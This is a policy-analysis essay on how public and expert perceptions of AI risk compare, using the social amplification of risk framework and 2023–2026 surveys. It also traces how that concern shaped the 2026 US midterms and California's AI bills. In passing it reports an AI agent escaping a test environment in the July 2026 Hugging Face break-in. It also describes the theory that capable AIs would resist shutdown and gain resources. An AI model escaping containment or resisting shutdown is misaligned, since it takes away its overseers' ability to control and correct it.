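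Critics raised this tension immediately, including the Dutch science scholar Arie Rip and Rayner (1988), whose commentary *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* appeared in the same issue of the journal. According to a 2022 summary of the objection by Kasperson and colleagues, the framework favours an "objective" expert description of a risk and treats communication as distorting it. The amplification metaphor encourages this reading, since an amplifier needs an original signal.

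Jeanne and Roger Kasperson, Nick Pidgeon and Paul Slovic replied in 2003 that the framework does not assume that a single true baseline always exists. They argued that experts also filter information, and that the public may disagree with experts because it attends to different aspects of a hazard. Other critics thought that the sender-and-receiver model left out culture and power. In *Anticipating or Accommodating to Public Concern?*, Wardman and Lofstedt report the supporters' answer that amplification cannot happen unless people actively interpret what they hear.

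These replies are fair to the theory, but researchers still rely on experts to find their cases. The 2022 paper itself describes amplification as strong public concern about hazards that experts rate as fairly low in risk.

Busby and Onggo, in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, propose giving up the idea of a true level of risk where the science is uncertain or disputed. They argue that researchers can often say only that each group believes the other is amplifying or attenuating the risk. Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, make the same point about outbreaks of diseases that spread from animals to people. They describe amplification as an accusation people make to explain why others react differently.

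Treating amplification only as an accusation fits the AI dispute of September 2026 well, when Trump accused company leaders of exaggerating and they accused the industry of recklessness. But some Britons mistakenly thought the evidence on the MMR vaccine was evenly balanced, and a researcher who takes this view cannot say they were wrong.

Experts' judgements also depend on their jobs. Urquhart, Potter and colleagues (2017), in *Expert risk perceptions and the social amplification of risk*, interviewed 37 scientists, officials and others who dealt with two threats to British trees. One was the oak processionary moth, whose caterpillars strip oaks and have toxic hairs that irritate skin and eyes. A scientist who helped write the official risk analysis said that it emphasised damage to trees and mentioned the hairs only in passing because it had to justify action under a particular law. A health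 official who also dealt with meningitis considered the rashes minor, while public park managers worried about visitors. Such differences affect which facts a risk assessment includes, as happened with EDB, but do not make the experts' facts wrong.

### Why AI is harder than vaccines

Researchers could check public beliefs about vaccines against records of hundreds of thousands of children. False balance in news coverage misled people about the MMR vaccine because journalists were misreporting a settled answer. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that an AI agent can escape a test environment, but a single escape is very little evidence of how often such escapes would end in disaster.

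The people closest to the technology also disagree. The utility at Three Mile Island reassured the public, whereas some of the strongest warnings about AI in 2026 came from AI companies' own leaders and staff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Yann LeCun, a leading researcher who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent. Almost any public belief about the chance of extinction would match that of some expert.

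Surveys narrow the range somewhat. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
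|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The two figures for 2023 cannot both be right, because extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Researchers evidently respond to a question's wording much as the public does. Medians also don't show how widely estimates vary. Roughly 40 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10 percent chance.

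Participants in the tournament debated for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the specialists and superforecasters remained far apart. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This error is a reason to be cautious about using their extinction estimates as a standard in late 2026, though it doesn't prove that those estimates were too low.

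In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 experts to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. The experts fell into two clusters: those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that people may fail to control. The table shows average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
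|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

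Academics and industry staff were near the middle on whether the risks are overstated, but both groups mostly agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. The least concerned experts also knew the least about safety research, and Field suggests that better explanations of its basic concepts might change their minds. Concern could equally lead to familiarity, because people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Only one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

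It is unclear which experts to compare the public with. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the field because the arguments worried them. Other AI researchers are a broader group, but many earn their living from the technology and have not studied its risks. Using either group's median estimate as the standard also assumes that the right amount of concern depends only on how likely a disaster is.

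Price rejects that assumption by comparing emergency doctors, who accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He uses the same reasoning to demand stronger evidence from people who dismiss the danger of extinction. He considers the objection that this reasoning would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster, and answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

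Price's argument justifies worrying about a 5 percent chance of extinction, but it doesn't show how much people should worry or what they should give up to reduce the danger. False alarms can also do harm, as Germany's early closure of its reactors probably did.

### The level of concern

In general, the public is more alarmed about AI than AI researchers are. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 scenarios, from biased decisions and privacy violations to terrorists with AI weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. The gap in likelihood was wider for existential risks than for risks in general.

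Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the voters were too frightened or the experts too complacent. The experts were authors from three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 1.5 percent of the 8,000 invited took part, and they may not be typical.

The Pew Research Center's comparison, published in April 2025, had larger samples, with 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

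Differences in perceived benefits account for much of this gap. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts. Each participant rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, which included AI that creates many jobs and AI that considers humans a threat. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how useful it would be, and how positively they felt about it overall. Experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did.

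The two groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. Risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgement, and a third as much in the experts'. The public could therefore like a scenario less than the experts did, even if both groups agreed exactly on how risky and useful it was. This is a difference in values, and knowing more about AI does not make an expert's weighting correct.

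Whether the public is too alarmed about extinction depends on which experts it is compared with. People who fear that AI could destroy humanity are more worried than the typical conference author, but they agree with many signatories of the 2023 and 2026 warnings. In a Politico poll, 17 percent of Americans called the risk "almost certain". Any of them who meant that extinction itself was almost certain were far more alarmed than the median researcher in each of these surveys.

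### The order of the risks

The public and experts agree much more on how risks rank than on how high to rate each one. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, both voters and experts considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging if they happened. This result gives little support to the complaint that warnings of extinction have made the public lose all sense of proportion.

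Pew's figures also show partial agreement. The table gives the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned about each possible harm.

| Possible harm | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI impersonates people | 78% | 65% |
| People's information is misused | 71% | 60% |
| People get inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| People become less connected to one another | 57% | 37% |
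| People lose jobs | 56% | 25% |
| AI makes biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public and experts had the same top three worries. Among lower-ranked worries, the public was about equally concerned about bias, jobs and human connection, while experts were much more concerned about bias than about jobs. Expert opinion is a doubtful standard on jobs, because being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what employers will do with it.

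Voters and experts differed most clearly on misuse in the 2024 survey. Voters considered it both likelier and more damaging, relative to other risks, than experts did. Misuse was also the greater concern in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll came out weeks after the news about escaped agents and the leaders' calls for a slowdown, so those events had not made rogue AI the main fear. But the poll offered only two dangers, so respondents who worried most about jobs or false information had to choose one of them.

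The public is about as aware as experts are that AI is less likely to cause catastrophe than everyday harm, but it puts more emphasis on malicious people and lost jobs when ranking the risks.

### How harm would come about

People can rank a danger correctly and still misunderstand how it would arise. Quinnipiac's result suggests that most Americans do not see a film-style machine revolt as the main threat, although many picture AI as a robot. But Quinnipiac did not ask what might lead an autonomous agent to do harm. A respondent who chose "autonomous AI agents" could have been thinking of Skynet or of the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no hatred of people.

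Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters who considered AI misuse likely also tended to expect political and economic crises, and that those who expected such crises tended to consider catastrophe likely. Experts' estimates of these risks were less closely related to one another. Voters may believe that a terrorist attack or a financial crash would lead to wider collapse. The same pattern would also appear if some voters simply worry more than others about every risk.

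A few public beliefs are wrong by any expert standard, such as the idea that an AI needs a body or consciousness to cause a catastrophe. On other questions, experts disagree, so there is no single expert view to compare public beliefs with. In Field's survey, for example, 51 percent of experts agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, while 35 percent thought people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved.

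Of the experts Field surveyed, 63 percent had also never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the main theory of why an AI might resist. It predicts that capable systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to protect themselves and gain resources, since both help with almost any task. The public probably has a poor understanding of how AI could escape control, but many professionals may not understand this point much better.

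## From public concern to demand for policy

Public worry about AI, justified or not, changes the law only if politicians act on it. By late 2026, large majorities of Americans supported stricter rules on AI, but very few named AI as one of the country's main problems.

### From worry to law

Public concern about AI can fail to produce policy at any of several steps. Worried people first have to support a particular measure, such as requiring companies to test their models. The measure then has to be salient to them, meaning that they care about it more than about most other issues. If it is, they may protest, write to a legislator or vote for a candidate who favours it. Finally, a politician has to notice and decide that the votes to be gained outweigh what the measure's opponents can offer or threaten.

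In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. In his model, demand for more policy, R, equals P* − P, where P* is the amount of policy people want and P is the amount they think they have. When R is positive, politicians gain by doing more. Once they do, P rises and demand fades. The model works only if people notice what the government does, and they seldom follow policy on issues they rarely think about.

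Later research supports this. Paul Burstein reviewed the published studies in 2003 and found that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one on salient issues. He warned that the conclusion might not apply widely, because pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent. In 2012 Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 policies in the American states. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on salient issues.

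A policy can fail even with overwhelming public support. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on more gun sales. A bill to require them won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. People who gave priority to gun rights were more likely than supporters of gun control to donate money to their cause.

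Trippenbach and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in November 2025. Citing work by the political scientist Jason Barabas, they argued that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public considers a low priority. They therefore expected American policy to favour the technology industry unless campaigners could create "policy demand", meaning public support strong enough to influence politicians.

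### What Americans say they want

Public support for regulating AI was already widespread in autumn 2026. Quinnipiac University found that 91 percent of Americans thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gave the same survey's figures on the pace of development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The table lists these results alongside the Politico poll that The Express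 Tribune reported.

| Poll, September 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% for, 9% against |
| Quinnipiac | What AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico | Pause AI or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| AP-NORC | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
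| Bryson Gillette | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |

Quinnipiac found that 77 percent of respondents wanted to stop or slow AI development, while Politico found only 48 percent in favor of a pause. Much of the gap comes from the answer options. Politico offered a choice between pausing, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing, because advanced AI could bring large benefits. This left no good answer for people who wanted slower progress, and about a fifth of respondents chose neither option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most likely, a clear majority wanted a slower pace and a smaller group, perhaps a third, wanted a halt.

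Support for safety standards was 86 percent even when the question mentioned slower AI development as a drawback, though many respondents wanted slower development anyway. The majority might have been much smaller if the question had mentioned higher prices or fewer jobs.

Most people did not seem to put the race with China ahead of safety. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half considered competing with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of human control of AI. Party mattered more for a pause, with 58 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 44 percent of Donald Trump's supporting one.

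### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, Trippenbach's organisation, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. At the time, around 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

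American polls showed a similar pattern a year later. In July 2026, 49 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). That was close to the 54 percent for the price of electricity and higher than the 44 percent for people unable to find work. But when Pew asked voters what they most wanted candidates to talk about, economic issues led by a wide margin, and many people mentioned prices.

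The contrast is starker in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, in which Americans name the country's most important problem each month in their own words and can name more than one. From March to September 2026, no more than 1 percent named the advancement of computers or technology. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration.

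Gallup's figures are a severe test for two reasons. Its September poll is dated September 1, so many people probably answered before Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown on September 12. The open question also gives low figures for issues that voters care about. Only 3 percent named healthcare, but *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that it was one of the three leading priorities in Gallup's own midterm survey, along with the economy and the war in Iran.

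When polls gave voters a list of issues, they still ranked others above AI. The economy ranked first in Pew's October survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to give high priority to lowering the cost of living, and seven in ten to ending the war with Iran. AI ranked well behind the economy and living costs in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). September's warnings had therefore not moved AI near the top by the time people voted.

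### What AI did in the midterms

On election day, November 3, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, according to the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

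CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), a report on exit polls, seems to contradict him, since it found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But a voter can call many things a major factor and still base their vote on one of them. The report also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For these voters, the issue was not salient enough to outweigh party loyalty.

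Voters who wanted to slow AI also had trouble deciding which party to support. In July, 51 percent of Americans told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), although 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC survey disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In New York's 12th District, the Democratic rivals Micah Lasher and Alex Bores had both campaigned on AI safety.

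In the 41 local contests, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement to review such projects. Opposition had grown quickly before the votes. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that it rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent and was strongest among people with postgraduate degrees. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that an Annenberg poll found 49 percent opposed early in 2026 and 61 percent that summer.

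Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He thought they were responding to public resistance, which is a plausible guess, but he had not seen their private polling.

### Did extinction warnings mobilise people?

Trippenbach and colleagues claimed in 2025 that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public, and that everyday concerns would do better. The first claim has mostly held up. Company leaders, scientists and a real break-in by an AI agent all put the danger in the news, yet almost nobody voted because of AI. Americans told pollsters they supported a slowdown, but that is the first step of the sequence, and the researchers never denied that people would take it.

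The second half has a more mixed record. People did mobilise over concrete concerns, and their objections to data centres included electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. But the researchers had expected jobs and children to be the strongest themes. Unemployment and jobs together drew only 1 percent in Gallup's September question, and Mamo admitted that policymakers had no robust answer for workers who feared losing their jobs to AI. Data centres, by contrast, are built in specific places, where residents could vote against them.

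Warnings about AI may have mobilised people indirectly, by adding to opposition to data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, said that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties, and that broader worries about AI affected how people saw data centres. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" buildings and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Nobody has measured how many of the votes against data centres came from fear of AI and how many from fear of higher bills. If many came from fear of AI, warnings of catastrophe did mobilise people, but to oppose data centres rather than to demand safety tests on AI models.

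### Stories in two California bills

Congress had passed no general AI safety rules by the end of October 2026. Mousicos reported then that it had passed no AI laws, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. California has gone further than Congress, and two of its debates show how stories enter legislation.

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against disasters such as mass casualties and to be able to shut a model down. Both sides argued about the narrative of AI risk as well as the bill's text. More than 125 entertainers and other Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda, who starred in *The China Syndrome*, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, blamed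 such rules on an "illusion" of existential risk spread by a few think tanks. Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs, an argument in line with the distraction hypothesis.

Polls gave Newsom little guidance on the bill. A YouGov poll for an organisation that supported it found 78 percent of American voters in favour. A California Chamber of Commerce poll, whose question stressed fines on small startups, found 28 percent in favour. Few respondents can have known the bill well, so their opinions probably came mostly from the wording of the questions.

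The legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats in Congress had opposed it. Newsom said he vetoed it because it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a panel of experts for advice. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

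The panel recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which contained all three. It dropped the broad liability that companies had fought, and Anthropic endorsed it. The timing suggests that warnings put catastrophe on the legislature's agenda, lobbying helped defeat the stricter version, and expert advice supplied most of the final law's content. The catastrophe story still appears in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that evades its developer's control.

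The second case began when Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and campaigned for SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots. Newsom signed it in October 2025, citing young people harmed by technology. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. On the same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that technology groups had lobbied against, saying it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Advocates used the same stories to support both bills. The stories seem to have made it hard for Newsom to do nothing, but they did not determine how strict the law would be.

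### Two worries about policy that follows stories

Laws written in response to a vivid story may target the wrong risk. In 1999 Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which people repeat a frightening claim because others do, until officials feel obliged to act on it. They proposed better insulating expert bodies from such public pressure. The alarm over the pesticide EDB fits their account, because it led to rules for EDB in food but not in leaded gasoline. The votes on data centres may be another example. A town that refuses one protects its own water and electricity, but the company can build elsewhere, and its models will be no safer. Mamo warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate.

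The opposite worry is that policy stalls without a story to prompt it. A bill to strengthen American drug law, introduced in 1933, made little progress in Congress. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people, and the law passed the next year. The federal review of EDB also dragged on until Florida began its recalls. When the public ranks an issue as low as AI, the people who follow it most closely between alarms are those with money at stake. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, argued after the midterms for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release, because he thought gradual, issue-by-issue regulation would be too slow.

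The second worry seems more serious for catastrophic risk. Legislators can amend a badly aimed chatbot rule after it fails, but if people wait for a disaster to supply the story, as the drug law's supporters did, the disaster may be too large for anyone to learn from. Legislators can reduce the first danger by letting a story start the process and asking experts to write the rules, as California did by accident. California's law was weaker and came a year later as a result, and companies also had that year to lobby.
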